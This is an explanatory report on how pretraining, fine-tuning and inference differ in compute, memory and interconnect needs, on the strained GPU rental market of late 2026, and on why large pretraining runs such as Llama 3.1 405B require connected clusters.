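# Which AI capabilities cheap, scattered computing power would spread: pretraining, fine-tuning and inference compared

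## What pretraining, fine-tuning and inference ask of hardware

Large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia, the main maker, shipped more than three million of them to data centres in 2023, according to *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of secondhand AI hardware. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia model), with less than 2% of it in any one data centre.

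An investment boom on this scale can end in a bust. If this one did, failed companies and their lenders might sell or rent out GPUs far below earlier prices, in lots of every size. This scenario is hypothetical and does not describe the market in December 2026. The GPUs' usefulness to their new owners would depend on the task, because building a model from scratch (pretraining), adapting an existing one (fine-tuning) and running one (inference) place very different demands on hardware. A hundred GPUs can be far too few for one of these tasks and more than enough for another.

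### From chip to cluster

A GPU is essentially a set of cores that multiply matrices, joined to a block of very fast memory, according to *How to Scale Your Model*, a guide written at Google DeepMind and quoted in *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026). The cores can only work on numbers that have been loaded into that memory. Cao and colleagues list the figures for several generations of GPU. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which it can read at 3,350 GB per second. The newer B200 has 192 GB and is a bit more than twice as fast at both computing and reading memory. A V100, which dates from 2018 and now sells secondhand for about $60, has 16 GB.

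A node is one server, typically with eight GPUs joined by very fast links. A cluster is many nodes in one place, joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. Interconnect means the links inside a node, across a cluster or between sites. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a cluster in which each GPU can send 900 GB per second to others in its own rack and 50 GB per second to other racks. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits (0.0075 GB) per second, according to Epoch AI, which is nearly 7,000 times slower than the link between racks.

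### Training a model and running it

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, sets the parameters by training the model to predict trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

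Post-training is all training after pretraining. Its simplest form is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical reports or exemplary answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. It cannot advance the frontier by itself because the teacher has to exist first, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can help abilities spread faster, even from models whose weights are secret.

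Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access.

Whether a model is dense or a mixture of experts matters a good deal for small owners. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Wojdyla's model has 384 experts in a layer and uses eight of them at a time, plus two that process every token. About 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters are active for any one token. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic a token needs, but all the parameters have to be in memory because the next token may go to other experts.

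### Two rules of thumb

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. When a token passes through a model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out this count and the matching one for training. Training begins with the same forward pass, then measures the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. At each layer the backward pass computes how the error would change with the layer's parameters, which gives the update, and how it would change with the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs for its own calculation. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each of these calculations costs as much as the forward pass. Two FLOP forward and four backward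 make six:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token read or written

Both rules leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. The computation it requires grows with the length of the text, but for a large model the omission becomes serious in training only when the model processes more than about 64,000 tokens at a time. Mixture-of-experts models also lose some efficiency to routing. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts active parameters into the formula, then treats routing as a separate overhead.

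The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. No training run reaches its chips' theoretical peak. The share of that peak that goes into training the model is called model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Wojdyla reports 21.5% for a large mixture-of-experts run, and Epoch AI assumes 30% for a frontier data centre. At 30%, a single H100 would take more than six years to train INTELLECT-1, and a node of eight would take nearly ten months. A cluster of 1,000 would take a little over two days if its links were fast enough.

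Mistral Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). During inference, each token takes 2 × 49 billion, or 98 billion, FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, a tenth of a second's work for one H100 at its peak. One secondhand chip would therefore have enough compute to serve a small office, but the model does not fit in its memory.

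### Compute, memory and links

A job's hardware needs depend on its total compute, the memory that must sit together, and the data that must cross the links while it runs. Engineers can often trade one of these against another, according to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a training guide from the company Hugging Face. For instance, they can discard intermediate results and recompute them later. According to *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026), this takes 30% more compute and cuts the memory those results occupy by over 80%. Such trades have limits and cannot make up for a large shortfall in any one of the three.

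**Total compute** is the easiest of the three requirements to meet with fewer chips, because an owner with half as many can wait twice as long. But the amount needed varies enormously. Fine-tuning a model of INTELLECT-1's size on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 34 minutes on one H100 at 30% utilization. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take one H100 about 53,000 years at the same utilization.

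Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate an attempt and another to compare it with a reference model, at 2 FLOP per parameter each, plus the usual 6 for the update. The total is 10 FLOP per parameter for each token of the attempts, so total compute depends mostly on how many attempts are generated. The FLOP count understates the time spent generating, because the chips produce each attempt one token at a time and spend much of that time waiting for memory.

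**Memory** is easy to overlook when considering only compute. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 take up 1,000 GB, which requires thirteen H100s. Each conversation adds a cache of its earlier tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives an example in which this cache takes 8 GB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, although many newer designs shrink it.

Memory speed matters as well as memory size. To write one token for one user, the chips must read all the active weights, 49 GB in this case. At an H100's speed, the reading takes about 15 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.1 milliseconds. *MLSYSIM* (2026) finds the same imbalance in a simulation of a much smaller model on a single GPU, where 10% more memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8% and 10% more arithmetic speed did not reduce it. Operators use the otherwise idle cores by answering many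 users at once.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Wojdyla counts 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for running averages that steady the updates. A model with 10 billion parameters, which runs in 20 GB at 2 bytes each, therefore needs 160 GB to train, not counting intermediate results. Fine-tuning all the parameters needs the same 16 bytes as pretraining, however few the examples. For a trillion-parameter model that means 16,000 GB, the memory of 200 H100s, even though the job might involve very little arithmetic. Many people therefore freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. However, *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design* cites several studies in which such methods did worse than full fine-tuning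 on specialised tasks. Reinforcement learning needs roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much memory per parameter as ordinary fine-tuning, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because generation and scoring also use memory.

**Data crossing the links** determines whether separate GPUs can work as one machine. In the simplest form of parallel training, every group of GPUs holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the text, and then swaps gradients with all the others before the next step. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, call a job "communication bound" when these exchanges take longer than the calculation, at which point adding chips speeds up training very little. Epoch AI worked out an extreme case, in which a model of 671 billion parameters (the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3) is trained this way over home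 connections. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 of them, so training would take 5,000 years. Over a single 50 GB-per-second link, the same exchange would take under two minutes. Low-communication training aims to reduce the time spent on exchanges by having groups of GPUs share data rarely or in compressed form.

Inference needs much less bandwidth between chips. Copies of a model that serve different users don't need to exchange data. If a copy is too big for one GPU, it can be split so that each GPU holds a few layers and sends on only their output. Cao and colleagues split a 70-billion-parameter model this way across as many as 80 old V100s and needed 3.125 GB per second between chips. Any decent server network can carry that, but a home connection is about 400 times too slow.

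| Job | Total compute | Memory that must sit together | Data across the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very large; trillions of tokens | About 16 bytes per parameter, plus intermediate results | Heavy and constant |
| Full fine-tuning | Small | As for pretraining | Heavy if the model spans several nodes, but soon over |
| Reinforcement learning | Varies with the number of attempts | More than for fine-tuning | New weights go out, finished attempts come back; some delay does no harm |
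| Distillation | Teacher's inference plus student's fine-tuning | The whole teacher to run; 16 bytes per parameter for the student | Between teacher and student, only text |
| Inference | Small per token; grows with use | About 0.5 to 2 bytes per parameter, plus a cache for each user | None between copies; moderate inside a split copy |

### What a lower price would remove

Getting enough total compute is mainly a matter of money. Training INTELLECT-1 would take about 56,000 H100-hours at 30% utilization. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that costs $112,000. At $0.20 an hour, it costs about $11,000, which a keen amateur could afford. The same price drop would cut the cost of a run on the scale of Grok 4 from roughly $940 million to $94 million. Many more organisations could afford that, but it is still expensive and covers only chip time.

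How useful cheap GPUs are depends partly on the links between them. Thirteen H100s in two neighbouring servers can hold Mistral Large 4, but thirteen spread across thirteen cities would run it very badly, despite having the same total memory. Someone who buys a whole bankrupt data centre gets its network too, whereas someone who buys the GPUs at auction may get only the cards. Buyers also have to pay for electricity. Cao and colleagues found that their V100s, though almost worthless secondhand, still cost about 1.5 times as much per token over three years as H100s when running the 70-billion-parameter model at Chinese power prices.

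Some of the inputs to AI development don't come from the chip market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a leading developer needs extensive data and specialised labour as well as compute. A bust might release some of that labour, but the chips' new owners would still have to learn how to use it. The report also argues that distillation and decentralised training already let actors with fewer resources develop and deploy powerful systems. Epoch AI is more sceptical about decentralised training, because the largest decentralised pretraining runs it found had used about 1,000 times less compute than the biggest models of 2025.

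A buyer in a glut would also have many free models to start from. Mistral put the weights of Large 4 online in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag appears longer in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

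INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch AI's general capability index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for download in April 2026, scores about 152. INTELLECT-1 dates from 2024, and the same compute would produce a better model today, but someone who used cheap GPUs to repeat such a run would very likely end up with a weaker model than they could have downloaded. The test for each kind of job is therefore which capabilities cheap GPUs would give actors beyond what they could already get from an open-weight model and a modest budget for running it.

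## The strained GPU clouds of late 2026 and the hardware a bust would release

Many of the cheap GPUs in a bust would probably come from neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs, often bought with debt. CoreWeave and Nebius are two of the best known. Their bigger rivals, hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have profits from other businesses to fall back on. Between October and December 2026, investors and lenders lost much of their confidence in the neoclouds, although GPUs were still expensive to rent.

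### The squeeze on the neoclouds

CoreWeave and Nebius lost roughly half their stock-market value in the month to 6 November, according to *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (Thoelcke, 2026). Both fell another 11% on 24 November. That day the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a "broader pricing cooldown" for Nvidia's AI chips (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

*CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* (Sirois, 2026) reports that both companies said customers wanted more computing power than they could deliver. Their weak point was borrowing. A neocloud borrows to buy chips and repays the loan by renting them out, so it depends on lenders for each new data centre. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) puts the interest rate on 96% of CoreWeave's debt at 7%, a rate the company gets because its customers have top credit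 ratings. Buyers wanted 15% to 16% on its ordinary bonds, which pay for the next round of building. At 15% instead of 7%, every $1 billion borrowed costs another $80 million a year.

*Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi in October, while the high-yield bond market waited for the US midterm elections. A bridge loan is meant to be replaced with longer-term debt. If the borrower can't sell bonds before the loan comes due, it has to find the money elsewhere or default. *Neoclouds Stack* also found that neoclouds were now borrowing for short periods and against their hardware, so a lender could take a neocloud's GPUs if it defaulted.

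The research firm Gartner (2026) calculated in October that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expected no more than $3.6 trillion of AI revenue tied to those data centres (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). It also predicted that over 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030 because of cost pressure and the lack of a distinctive business model. The revenue gap assumes that companies carry on with their spending plans, which they would probably cut if the revenue did not appear. A neocloud can also lose its independence without going bust. In June, Gartner had described specialised neoclouds as gaining ground against the hyperscalers. Both forecasts could come true if the business grows and larger companies buy most of the firms in it, but those takeovers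 would release no hardware.

At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of capacity. On 3 December, the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI developers seemed to have rented too many servers, citing brokers who match buyers and sellers of GPU time. According to *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026), one of these brokers said that a well-known AI startup had begun reselling capacity to other firms, even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. McKay also relays reports that some companies were rushing to sell off GPU stock and that prices for multi-year rental contracts had fallen considerably.

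### How rents could be high while contract prices fell

All this followed a year of steep price rises. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) introduced a public index of what customers pay for an H100 on a one-year contract, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Until late 2025, providers had plenty of spare GPUs and competed hard on price. The index fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026. By then, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had sold out.

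The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, became much more expensive after that. FutureSearch's *Monthly average compute price of NVIDIA's H200* (2026) gives the mid-June range of the data firm Ornn's index, which tracks actual rental deals, as $3.47 to $3.78 an hour. In late November the chip rented for $6.53 an hour, according to Parekh, even though Ornn's index for it had dropped 16% since the start of the month. The price of the newer B200 had fallen 9% from its peak but was still 48% higher than in late August. The price of the B300, the newest of the three, had fallen 24% since mid-October.

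A third set of figures covers the prices providers advertise, which may differ from what customers pay. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks 17 GPU models at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, prices rose sharply for chips from 2024 onwards, rose slightly for chips from 2020 to 2023, and fell for older ones. The newest group mixes the B300 with a gaming card, and the providers in the sample change, so the direction of each figure is more informative than its level.

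| Rent per GPU-hour | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H200, market rate (FutureSearch; Parekh) | $3.47–3.78 (mid-June 2026) | $6.53 (late November 2026) |
| Chips from 2024 onwards, posted median (Sarı) | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, posted median (Sarı) | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) |
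| Older chips, posted median (Sarı) | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) |

High rents today are compatible with falling prices for multi-year contracts because the two cover different periods. The spot price is what a customer pays to use a chip right away. A three-year contract also covers two later years, when the chip will be older and there may be many more like it. Suppose customers expect a GPU to rent for $6 an hour this year, $4 next year and $2 the year after. A fair three-year price is then about $4 an hour. If they lower their forecasts for the later two years to $2.50 and $1, the fair three-year price drops to about $3.20, while the spot price stays at $6.

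Customers had reasons to lower their forecasts. Parekh quotes a June estimate by JPMorgan that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New US rules were also shutting Chinese companies out of data centres in Southeast Asia, which might send some of those chips to the United States. Still, there is less public evidence for the fall in multi-year prices than for the earlier rise in rents. The evidence for the fall comes mainly from press reports, because SemiAnalysis tracks contracts of up to five years but publishes only the one-year H100 figure.

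SpaceX, whose AI unit rents out a very large stock of Nvidia chips, was among the first to cut its prices. In November it lowered its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12, about what its big customers were already paying. After Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour. That was 23% below the market rate but still at least 32% above the market rate in June.

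Reselling is weak evidence of a glut, because renters also do it during shortages. In March, when almost no capacity was available, SemiAnalysis heard of customers splitting up their clusters and subletting the pieces. One company may have too many GPUs while another can't find any. In November, startups that rent GPUs to run models for others were struggling to find enough capacity, and some had begun buying their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*.

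Falling token prices are a more worrying sign for the neoclouds, whose customers rent GPUs to sell tokens. According to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), token prices plunged in 2026 as cheap open models spread and OpenAI and Anthropic fought over market share. People used more AI, but spending on it slowed sharply. Companies can keep renting GPUs at rising prices and selling tokens at falling ones only while investors cover the difference or the chips produce many more tokens per hour. Otherwise, GPU rents have to come down.

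Rents would have to fall 88% from November's posted median for chips of the H100's generation to reach $0.20 an hour, the low price assumed earlier for an H100. So although lenders were nervous and prices were softening in December 2026, the market was far from a glut.

### What a failed provider would leave behind

GPUs make up most of the value of the equipment inside a server. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives the median asking price for a server with eight of them:

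- New B300 server: $544,280, or $68,035 per GPU
- New H100 server: $324,438, or $40,555 per GPU
- Refurbished H100 server: $246,000, or $30,750 per GPU

Sellers' prices for similar machines differed by a factor of about 1.7, and the index uses asking prices, which may be higher than the sale prices. Even so, a 24% discount for a refurbished server is small. One seller offered a new H100 baseboard, the board that carries the eight GPUs and the fast links between them, for $179,000. A buyer would still need CPUs, ordinary memory, storage, power supplies, cooling and a case.

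A provider that has been buying GPUs for several years owns several generations of them. The older ones probably become available first, because customers with long leases on them move to better chips. Anthropic, for example, was giving up H200s while still adding to its total computing power. McKay reports that it had recently taken on spare capacity from SpaceX.

None of the server prices includes the network that joins the servers. It consists of network cards, switches and a lot of cable, which engineers lay out for a particular number of machines in a particular building. The largest customers often choose the network and storage themselves, according to SemiAnalysis. A buyer could move this equipment to another site, but would have to install and test it again.

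Many providers lease their space and buy electricity under contract. These agreements are liabilities as well as assets, because the provider has to pay whether or not anyone rents its GPUs. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 GPUs, a version of the B300 for large racks, or about 2 kilowatts each. A cluster of 1,000 would need 2 megawatts, more than most ordinary buildings can supply, and even eight would need about 17 kilowatts. Political resistance to data centres could make sites with a working power supply more valuable. McKay notes that a growing number of Democrats had proposed limits on where companies can build data centres, a halt to construction, or both.

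Contracts with customers can be worth more to a lender than the equipment. According to SemiAnalysis, the GPU rental market has three parts:

- **Short-term rentals** last under three months and often use whatever capacity is left over.
- **Mid-term contracts** run from three months to about three years and suit smaller AI companies.
- **Long-term contracts** last four or five years and go mostly to AI labs, for clusters of 50 megawatts or more.

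Neoclouds use the long-term contracts to get better terms on their loans. Often a hyperscaler signs the contract and rents the capacity on to a lab, so the lender can rely on the hyperscaler's credit. If the neocloud went bankrupt, both the lab and the lender would want the machines to keep running, so much of the best hardware might never reach the open market. Either side can end SpaceX's leases with 90 days' notice, however, which could quickly return a lot of capacity to the market.

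A provider also employs people to keep the cluster running, because large clusters break down often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, about one every three hours. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused around half of them. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 1,000 GPUs would stop about every two days, so the cluster's owner needs people to find the faulty part, replace it from a stock of spares and restart the job from its last saved state. A job on a single server would stop only about every nine months, so the server's owner can manage without a repair team.

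### Why a lender would keep a cluster running

When a borrower defaults, US law usually lets the lender sell or lease out the equipment that secures the loan, although a bankruptcy filing puts this on hold. A lender with a claim on a cluster such as Colossus, SpaceX's giant complex in Memphis, would have to decide whether to break it up or look for a new tenant.

The difference between renting out GPUs and selling them can be large, as with the H200s that Anthropic gave up. Fully rented at $5 an hour each, 50,000 of them would bring in $6 million a day, or about $2.2 billion a year, before the cost of power and staff. At the asking price for refurbished H100 servers, 50,000 GPUs would sell for about $1.5 billion. H200s should sell for more than H100s, but putting more than 6,000 servers up for sale at once would push the price down. The owner would also lose rent while workers took the cluster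 apart.

Operators might keep their GPUs running even at much lower rents. A GPU that draws 2 kilowatts uses about $0.16 of electricity an hour at an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new owner who bought the whole site cheaply out of bankruptcy would have little debt to repay and could make money on rents that would have ruined the previous owner. But a rent of $0.20 an hour would leave only about $0.04 after electricity, which staff and repairs could use up. That makes $0.20 close to the lowest rent at which a professional operator would keep such machines running.

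Breaking up a cluster makes sense once the rent no longer covers its running costs or the owner can put the site's power to better use. The owner of a site with a fixed power supply may earn more by replacing H100s with the much faster B200s than by repairing the old chips. Owners make this swap in good times too, which is why refurbished H100 servers are already on sale. A bust would put more of them on sale if there were too few customers to rent all the old chips. But it could also slow the swap to new chips, because owners without credit can't buy them.

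A bust would therefore probably make whole clusters cheaper to rent before it put large numbers of secondhand parts on the market. Small customers might see lower rents first, as they did when SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters, because its biggest customers already paid the lower rate. Large customers could still take most of the capacity. During the shortage, AI labs kept H100s and H200s off the market by renewing their leases, according to SemiAnalysis, and the richest labs might use a bust to expand.

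### Four forms of released hardware

The hardware could reach new users in four forms, which differ in how many GPUs can work on one job and how much the new user has to supply.

A **whole modern cluster** consists of Blackwell or newer chips, still in their racks, with the network, power and operating staff in place. It may have anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Most users would rent all or part of one from a bank, a buyer of the bankrupt company or a neocloud desperate for customers. These clusters can pretrain large models, but they are also the ones established AI companies most want.

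A **whole older cluster** has the same parts but uses chips such as the A100, H100 or H200. It needs more GPUs and more electricity to do the same work. Long-term customers leave these clusters when they upgrade, so universities, governments and smaller companies have a better chance of getting one. A buyer who can't keep the site has to move the cluster and rebuild it, and may end up with only separate servers.

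**Single eight-GPU servers** come from clusters that an owner has broken up. The links inside each server still work, and eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total. The fast network that joined the servers is gone, so a buyer who wants to connect several of them has to build a new one. Each server still needs far more power and cooling than an office computer.

**Loose cards** are GPUs without a server, and are the cheapest to buy one at a time. Some fit into an ordinary computer, but many data-centre GPUs are modules that need a matching baseboard or an adapter. The buyer has to provide everything else, and the connections between cards are usually much slower than those inside the original servers. Loose cards therefore best suit jobs that fit on one GPU or divide into parts that exchange little data.

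| Form | Included | The new user must supply | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole modern cluster | Blackwell or newer GPUs, network, site, power and staff | Rent, and people who can use it | Rental from a lender or new owner |
| Whole older cluster | A100s, H100s or H200s, with the same surroundings if the site stays open | Rent, or a new site and an operating team | Rental after a big customer leaves, or sale of the whole site |
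| Single eight-GPU servers | Eight GPUs and the links between them | Power, cooling, and a network to join several servers | Broker, auction or refurbisher |
| Loose cards | GPUs only | A computer or baseboard, power, cooling and all other links | Secondhand dealers and online marketplaces |

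## Llama 3.1 405B and later frontier runs: why pretraining is done in large connected sites

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, shows why companies that pretrain the largest models want whole clusters. The run is old by the standards of December 2026, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its network, division of work and breakdowns, while the leading closed labs publish much less about their newer runs.

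### Meta's cluster

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the notes in *Llama 3.1*. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's stated budget. At its largest, the job used 16,384 H100s, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations per second, a model FLOP utilization of 41%. At that rate the run needs about 26 million GPU-hours, or 67 days with all 16,384 GPUs running. That would cost about $53 million at $2 per GPU-hour and $5.3 million at $0.20.

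The GPUs were in one building, in a cluster of about 24,000. Each rack held two servers of eight GPUs, and the cluster was divided into eight pods of 192 racks, or 3,072 GPUs. Within a pod, all the GPUs could send data at their full 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second at the same time. The network between pods had a seventh of the capacity needed for all the GPUs to send at full speed, so Meta arranged the job to keep most traffic inside the pods. A separate storage system of 7,500 servers held the data and the saved states of the model.

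### One training step

The Llama 3.1 405B run trained 128 synchronized copies of the model, each spread over 128 GPUs. Each training step split a batch of about 16 million tokens among the copies, giving each one 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens.

In the forward pass, each of the 128 copies of the model ran its texts through 126 layers to predict each next token. In the backward pass, it used the errors to compute a gradient for every parameter. Each copy had processed different texts and so had different gradients, which the GPUs exchanged and averaged. The optimiser (the procedure that changes the weights) then moved each parameter slightly in the direction that reduced the average error. This left all the copies identical again before the next batch.

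At Meta's rate, each step took about six seconds, and the run needed roughly a million steps. Training of this kind is synchronous, so no copy of the model can start the next step until it has the new weights, which depend on the gradients from every other copy. The copies therefore have to exchange gradients within a few seconds at every step.

### Four ways to divide the work

**Data parallelism** divides the batch among copies of the model, which exchange gradients once per step. In Meta's layout, each GPU handled about 3.2 billion parameters. Their gradients, at 4 bytes each, came to about 13 GB, and the updated weights, at 2 bytes each, to about 6 GB. Sending both at 50 GB per second takes about 0.4 seconds. Much of this transfer can overlap with the calculation, because the gradients for the last layers are ready before those for the first. Data parallelism can therefore work over slower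 links than the other three methods, and Meta used it for the traffic that travelled furthest.

**Tensor parallelism** divides each matrix of weights among several GPUs. They multiply the same text by different parts of the matrix, then combine their partial results before any of them can go on. In the usual design, they do this four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Meta split each matrix across the eight GPUs in one server. Each GPU handled about eight layers and 16 texts per step, which required about 500 exchanges and 240 GB of data. An H100 can send about 450 GB per second to the others in its server, so this takes about half a second. Over the 50 GB-per-second cluster network, it would take nearly five seconds and could almost double the length of the step. Over a home connection, it would take about nine hours. If each exchange also took a tenth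 of a second to arrive, which is typical for an internet connection, 500 of them would add 50 seconds however little data they carried.

**Pipeline parallelism** divides the model's layers among groups of GPUs. The first group runs a text through the first few layers and passes the result to the next group. Meta used 16 of these groups, called stages. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each stage sends about 0.27 GB to the next and receives the same amount back in the backward pass, which the cluster network can easily carry.

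The main cost of a pipeline is idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first text reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the others finish. With *p* stages, *m* texts and *v* separate blocks of layers per stage, the idle time as a share of the working time is:

(*p* − 1) ÷ (*v* × *m*)

With 16 stages, 16 texts and one block per stage, the ratio of the GPUs' idle time to their working time is 15/16. Giving each stage eight small blocks from different parts of the model cuts this ratio to 12%, but each text then crosses between stages eight times as often. Meta used this kind of interleaving. Pipelines suit large models better than small ones. Epoch AI cites work by Ryabinin and colleagues showing that doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, which leaves more time for each transfer.

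**Expert parallelism** applies only to mixture-of-experts models, so Meta did not need it for Llama 3.1 405B. It places different experts on different GPUs. At each layer that contains experts, the GPUs send every token's numbers to whichever GPUs hold its chosen experts, then send the results back. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a study that models the performance of large training systems, describes this as an all-to-all exchange, because any GPU may have data for any other. The choice of experts also varies from batch to batch, so a GPU with a popular expert can delay the others. Developers try to keep this traffic on the fastest links, as in the cluster that trained Wojdyla's 535-billion-parameter model.

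| Method | What it divides | What the GPUs send | How often | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch of texts | Gradients and new weights | Once per step | Cluster network; tolerates some delay |
| Tensor | Each matrix | Partial results | Several times per layer | Inside a node |
| Pipeline | The layers | The output of one stage | Whenever a text changes stage | Cluster network |
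| Expert | The experts in a layer | Tokens to experts, and results back | Several times per mixture-of-experts layer | Inside a node or rack where possible |

Large runs combine these methods. Meta split the model into 8 tensor parts and 16 pipeline stages and ran 128 copies of it, which accounts for the 16,384 GPUs (8 × 16 × 128). In the last part of the run, which used texts of up to 131,072 tokens, Meta also divided each text among 16 GPUs, and MFU dropped to 38%.

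Adding GPUs speeds up a pretraining run only up to a point. When Meta doubled its GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384, it kept the batch size the same, so each copy of the model had half as many texts to process per update. The share of the GPUs' peak computing speed used for training (MFU) fell from 43% to 41%. A larger batch would give the GPUs more work between data exchanges, but beyond a certain size, extra texts improve each update very little.

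### Where the 5,000 years come from

Epoch AI reached its figure of 5,000 years for training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size over home connections by assuming plain data parallelism, 14.8 trillion tokens of text and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second:

- Number of updates: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000
- Data per update: 671 billion gradients × 32 bits × 2 (once out, once back) ≈ 43 trillion bits
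- Time per update: 43 trillion bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days
- Whole run: 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years

The same sum for faster links shows how far apart the internet and a cluster are:

| Link | Speed | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 0.0075 GB/s | 8 days | About 5,000 years |
| Business internet line, 10 gigabits | 1.25 GB/s | 72 minutes | 32 years |
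| One GPU's link to the cluster network | 50 GB/s | 107 seconds | 10 months |
| One H100's links inside its server | 450 GB/s | 12 seconds | 1 month |
| 128 cluster links working in parallel | 6,400 GB/s | 0.8 seconds | 2 days |

The last row is closest to how a real cluster works. The cluster spreads a copy of the model over many GPUs, and each GPU sends only its share of the gradients over its own network connection, whereas a household has a single internet connection for all its traffic.

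Adding more households would not shorten the 5,000 years, because each would have less text to process but would still have to send a full set of gradients after every batch. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that every household can hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, that takes about 10,700 GB, or the memory of 134 H100s.

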